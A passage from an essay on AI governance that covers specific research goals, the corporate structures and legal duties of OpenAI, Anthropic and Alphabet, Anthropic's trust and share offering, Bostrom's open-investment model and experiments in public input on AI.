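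The rewritten goal is also neutral on AGI. The panel can buy a small program that reads chest X-rays if that works best. If a general model works better, its developer has good evidence that generality helps patients. Comparisons like this would help settle the question Blili-Hamelin and colleagues leave open.

But the specific goal would help far fewer people. If each clinic serves 10,000 people, the goal covers a million, or roughly one person in 8,000 worldwide. It offers nothing to a cancer patient in Peru, while the broader goal of benefiting "all of humanity" at least lets her ask what OpenAI has done for her. A hundred such projects would still leave most people out, and somebody would have to choose between the clinics in Zambia and the patient in Peru. The specific goal is also much less inspiring, which matters to an organisation that has to attract talented staff and billions of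 dollars.

A developer could keep its broad mission and also publish a few dozen specific goals each year, with outside panels that can stop the projects. The goals would show whether the developer was making progress on its mission, and keeping the mission would help it remember the people the goals left out. This would cost a large company relatively little, though failed projects might embarrass it.

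### How specific goals go wrong

People can meet a target without achieving its purpose. A clinic in the tuberculosis project could shorten its recorded waits by registering patients a week after they first arrived, or by treating everybody with a cough. The stopping condition guards against mistaken treatment, but catching late registration would require an audit, and every safeguard takes money and nurses' time.

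ARC is a set of puzzles that were easy for people and very hard for AI systems. Its designers hoped to encourage new approaches, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that intense publicity has made it one more score to chase. Private test questions help because developers can't train their models on them. Dalrymple argues that a proof is even harder to cheat because it has to cover every possible case, not only the ones in the test. But Ammann acknowledges that the guarantee then depends on the specification and its assumptions. For example, a firewall may provably block every attack on a list and still let in one that nobody thought to include.

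Specific goals can also steer researchers away from discoveries. Strategic Computing named its military applications in advance, and some of its more useful results came from outside those applications. Funders could set aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for research without targets and judge it over a longer period. They would again have to decide which researchers deserve this freedom, a problem DARPA's first managers solved by trusting people they knew.

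A goal may also go out of date. ARIA's plan to train specialised AI lasted less than two years before companies' progress overtook it, so a deadline in 2029 may be too distant for a project that depends on current models. Frequent reviews would help, but a developer could also use them to lower its target whenever it was about to miss it.

### Advice and compute

A more basic limitation of the recommendations by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that most of the people they address don't control much compute. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the paper was meant for AI researchers, especially technical ones, and that policymakers would need a different one. He and his colleagues write that companies' greater computing power gives industry researchers an advantage in setting the field's goals.

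Researchers have some influence over the goals of AI research. Conference reviewers could reject papers that claim generality without defining it, and organisers could ask authors what result would have proved them wrong. Several of the paper's authors work at companies, including Google, and can argue for different goals there. But a company doesn't need a conference's approval to train a model, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that companies already publicise major results online without peer review.

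Governments can give academics more compute. The United States does this through the National AI Research Resource, but the paper describes equality with industry as only an aspiration. University researchers could use public compute to pursue goals that companies neglect, though companies could carry on as before.

ARIA has tried to make its work attractive to companies. It plans to release its proof tools as open source, and Dalrymple thinks AI developers will want them because they need difficult new tasks to train their models on. If he is right, a small public programme could influence how the largest models learn to reason. It might also speed up AGI development, and ARIA could not control what the companies did with the improved models. Aguirre directs his proposals at governments instead, because they can pass laws limiting how much compute a developer uses.

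## Legal and public means of holding developers to a goal

Even without such laws, outsiders can try to hold developers to their own stated goals. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they are building AI to benefit humanity. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares their corporate structures with their conduct and concludes that all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission.

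### Three corporate forms

DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the shareholder votes through special shares. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. OpenAI and Anthropic have tied their missions to their legal structures in different ways.

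| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Public benefit corporation with a separate trust |
| Who can go to court over the mission | Nobody, since it is only a statement | Two attorneys general and large shareholders | Shareholders with at least $2 million in shares |
| Who chooses the directors | Shareholders, with the two founders in the majority | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust and the seven co-founders |
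| Required reporting on the mission | None | To shareholders every two years, plus notice to the attorneys general of major governance changes | To shareholders every two years |

When Google deleted its list of prohibited AI applications in 2025, it didn't need approval from shareholders or a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic can change most of their policies just as freely, but their directors have some legal duties that Alphabet's don't.

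### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Each company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter.

The law doesn't say how much each should count. Suppose a company could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model in March, but its safety staff want to keep testing until September. The directors could lawfully choose either date. If they were well informed and had no personal conflict of interest, a court would uphold their choice as long as someone of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it.

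The law protects directors who give up profit for the mission, but does little to make them do so. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic relies on this protection in its prospectus, where it warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

People harmed by a model can't sue the directors for balancing these interests badly. Only shareholders can, and they need 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares if that is less. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that investors had valued the company at $900 billion in May, so a 2 per cent stake would have cost $18 billion. At the offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), $2 million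 buys about 24,100 shares, which a medium-sized charity could afford.

The charity would probably still lose, because the directors have so much discretion. It might also struggle to find evidence. A public benefit corporation has to report on its mission only every two years and only to shareholders, and it doesn't have to use an outside standard.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

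OpenAI faces an additional check because a charity controls it. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its 2025 conversion. They were better placed than Musk because they could set terms before the conversion took effect, while the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

Their most unusual term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. In the example above, the directors would have to choose between March and September without considering the $5 billion.

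The Foundation's safety and security committee can also require safeguards or stop a release, even if the company could otherwise proceed. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, did not also sit on the company's board. It must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

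These terms are much stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule, but directors can still interpret them loosely. They might treat a shorter testing period as a product decision instead of a safety question. They could also argue that humanity benefits from getting a useful model sooner, so the mission favours a March release. The committee isn't very independent. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors stay off the company's board, so a committee of three or more must include at least one director who sits on both. If the directors all interpret the terms loosely, enforcement would depend on the attorneys general noticing and being willing to challenge one of the largest companies in their states.

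### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic thought the public benefit form gave its directors room to pursue the mission without making them accountable for it. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's solution, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect some of the company's directors.

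According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), the trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The company also had to tell them in advance about certain major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that by October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust could fill four. But one of those four had been empty since May, which left three trust appointees and three other directors, with Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie. The trust therefore went at least five months without the majority it was entitled to appoint, although it could have filled the empty seat.

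Critics had already doubted the trust's independence. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's lawyers described this as a failsafe, but it also meant that investors could overrule the trust in the sort of dispute it was created for. Outsiders couldn't tell how large a majority they would need because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement.

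The public offering gave the founders more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. Each founder has one vote on how to cast those votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of them can outvote all public investors combined. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had not had extra votes before.

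The trust's Class T directors still hold four of the board's seven seats, but the trust fully controls only three of them. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three Class T directors by itself. It also nominates the fourth, but appointing or removing that person requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect the other three directors.

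Suppose the founders wanted to release a model that the trust's three directors thought unsafe. If the other three directors sided with the founders, the seventh would decide. The trust could not replace that director during the dispute without the committee's approval. It also couldn't dismiss Amodei directly, because its power is over board seats.

In thezvi's reading of the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees agree. Employees get special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors better than the 2023 version did, but less well from the people whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

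Thezvi also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its appointees' backgrounds partly support this view. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made a career in AI safety. But Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, as Anthropic noted when the trust appointed him, and few AI researchers have that much experience of proving to a regulator that a product is safe.

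Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the trust will have the most power over the board. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for investors to replace them all at once.

### Does financial interest always win?

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is the clearest counterexample to Lévesque's conclusion. The company kept its two prohibitions even though it risked losing billions of dollars in revenue and couldn't count on a better reputation to make up for the loss.

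Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because Amodei worried about starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became much better known. Anthropic could not have known how large the market would be, so holding Claude back was a smaller sacrifice than it looks now.

OpenAI's delayed share offering is weaker evidence. Altman said the company put it off to deal with safety concerns, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO*. But OpenAI might have waited for commercial reasons alone, since it could still raise private money and would have had to describe that summer's security breaches to new investors.

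These cases show that Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping, but they don't show that corporate structures work. Amodei refused the Pentagon as chief executive, and the head of an ordinary company could have done the same. In 2022 Anthropic had not yet created its trust. In *Coming Soon*, a summary published two weeks before the report, Lévesque (2026) makes the more careful claim that corporate structure alone doesn't force companies to keep to their missions, which fits the evidence much better. Anthropic's structure probably made it easier for its leaders to give up income, but they still had to be willing to do it.

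Anthropic may become less willing to slow down as its bills grow, because a long slowdown would leave it paying for computing it did not need. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion and has committed nearly $900 billion to computing. Thezvi quotes contract terms that require Anthropic to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion regardless of how much computing it uses.

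Anthropic appears able to afford a pause of a few months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the share sale and a private placement brought in roughly another $105 billion. The total is more than three times its computing commitments for the next 12 months. If Anthropic refuses to pause, fear of losing customers to competitors will probably be a better explanation than lack of money.

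### The pause pledge Anthropic gave up

That fear was important in Anthropic's decision to weaken its best-known promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company pledged to pause training more powerful models if adequate safeguards were not ready. It removed this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now expects to hold back only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

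Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also said that some safeguards for the most capable models were probably beyond any single company, and that it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. In place of the pledge, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

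The argument is reasonable, but competitors existed in 2023 too, and the pledge was valuable because it applied even when it was hard to keep. Under the new condition, Anthropic is least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Thezvi finds the same position in the share-offering documents, where Anthropic tells investors that it won't slow down alone and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

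The policy then in force let the board approve revisions after consulting the trust, so no outsider had to agree to the change. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the state can't punish a developer for weakening its framework as long as the developer publishes the new version with a justification.

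Congress could make even this harder to enforce. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a leaked federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. To stop a company from training a dangerous model, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it a good reason to want judges to check the government's power over AI companies. But the order would expire after 45 days, which is very little time to fix a model that might cause a catastrophe. The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents.

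### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 took on even fewer legal duties. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish violations. He quotes the description of the commitment as "morally binding". The accord would give nobody a right to sue if a company ignored its auditor.

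The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. A listed company that told investors it was following the accord when it wasn't might face a claim for misleading them. Investors would be enforcing only honesty about the commitment, so a company could avoid such a claim by admitting that it had stopped complying.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-level access, provide independent knowledge of what happens inside a company. For example, an evaluator could notice, months before anyone leaked it, that a safety team wasn't getting the compute it had been promised. Evaluators can't stop a release or prevent a company from rewriting its policies, and they depend on the company for access.

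They might also make it easier for companies to slow down together, since each would need to check that the others had slowed down. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, Altman questioned whether OpenAI or Anthropic fully understood the other's safety practices, and warned that the race could encourage too much risk. Evaluators who worked at both companies could confirm that both had slowed down without revealing trade secrets to either. But the companies would first have to agree on what counts as slowing down, and let the evaluators tell a competitor what they had found.

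### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would give people around the world influence over AGI by letting them buy shares in the companies that build it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he argues that the present system already resembles this model.

His fullest example is a single listed American company, AGI Corp. Private investors, pension funds and governments everywhere could buy its shares, including governments the United States regards as rivals. One country might be allowed to own up to 20 per cent. Charities with a duty to all of humanity would ideally hold a large stake. The US government would regulate the company and could stop it from releasing an unsafe product, but it would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some of the data centres would be abroad to make breaking this promise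 expensive.

Bostrom thinks that powerful people and foreign states would be less inclined to seize or race against a company they partly owned. He also argues that property law is already well established, whereas a new international body for AGI might take too long to set up. There could be several such companies, though competition would make it harder for any of them to give up a profitable but harmful product.

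He defends the model's fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If the US government owned the project and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because nearly 96 per cent of humanity would have no stake.

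This comparison works for profits but not for control of a company like Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic's ordinary shares were spread around the world like other shares, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. Those shares carry only 49.9 per cent of the votes, and the founders have the rest. The coefficient for voting power is then

$$1 - 0.499 \times (1 - 0.91) \approx 0.955$$

which is practically the same as for Bostrom's nationalised project. He says that voting rights should ideally be widely spread as well, but his own example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. Investors could still earn money from AGI while having almost no say in what it was for.

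Most people also have no money to invest. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he asks whether they would have more under any realistic alternative. Governments and charities could buy shares for them, and taxes on the profits would spread the benefits further. This is a fair answer to the concern about income, but a Zambian pension fund with a thousandth of the shares couldn't expect to change what the company built.

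A more serious objection is that the model could give millions of people a financial reason to oppose safety rules. If a government ordered a six-month halt and AGI Corp's shares fell by 30 per cent, pensioners in dozens of countries would lose money. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than profit because AGI would also affect the rest of their lives. But each small investor would feel the loss immediately but bear only a tiny part of the responsibility for a disaster.

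The promise not to nationalise AGI Corp may also be hard to believe. A US government that thought it was about to lose control of a decisive military technology would be under great pressure to take over the company, whatever it had signed. The US government would probably be reluctant to let China own a fifth of the company in the first place. Data centres in many countries would also give spies and thieves more places to attack.

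Bostrom also suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. Under Delaware law, they would first need to own enough shares, as any other investor would. They could easily afford the $2 million stake required in a listed company, but the court would then apply the same lenient test to the directors' judgement.

### What happened when developers asked the public

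Developers have also tried asking people directly. Most of these experiments, unlike opinion polls, let participants write proposals or discuss the subject before they answered.

| Experiment | Participants | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's democratic-inputs grants, 2023 | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | $100,000 each to test ways for the public to set rules for AI | OpenAI created a small team to develop the ideas |
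| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | People proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's | Anthropic trained an experimental model and later added one principle to Claude's rules |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Small-group discussions with expert briefings, and surveys before and after | Advice to Meta on how chatbots should treat users |
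| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Three weekends of discussion | Advice to politicians on AI policy |

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI and measured its effect on a model more carefully than most such experiments do. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on an online platform designed to find agreement between groups with different opinions. The organisers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers during training. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list.

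Researchers then trained one model on each list. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine kinds of social difference. This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its product worse. But Anthropic did not release the public's model. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude 3.

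OpenAI's grants went to teams that tested methods for consulting the public, and OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding. One team asked Americans from both parties how ChatGPT should answer someone considering an abortion. Several teams found that people's opinions changed often and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in different countries about the rules for its models' behaviour. It adopted some of the changes they favoured and declined others.

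In all three company experiments, participants could influence only how a model behaved. They could say that a chatbot should be impartial about abortion, but nobody asked them whether the company should build a more capable model or spend the money on something else. Belgium's panel could discuss broader questions because a government had convened it, but it had no power over developers, and no leading developer is Belgian.

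The companies had practical reasons for asking volunteers about behaviour rather than about what to build. An engineer can turn a rule about impartiality into training data within weeks, and a bad rule is easy to remove. A decision about what to build may commit tens of billions of dollars for years, and a thousand volunteers wouldn't bear the loss if they were wrong. However, people who have to live with a technology have a claim to a say in whether it exists, even if they know less about it than its developers.

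A company could give the public a limited say without giving up control of its whole budget. OpenAI's Foundation, for example, could let an assembly of randomly chosen people require its safety committee to review a planned model before training began. The committee could still approve the model, but it would have to give the assembly its reasons.

Citizens' assemblies have had more influence when politicians promised beforehand to respond to them. In 2016, Ireland's parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law and committed to examining their recommendations. A parliamentary committee did so, and in 2018 voters approved changing the law in a referendum. None of the companies promised to let participants' answers affect which models it would build.
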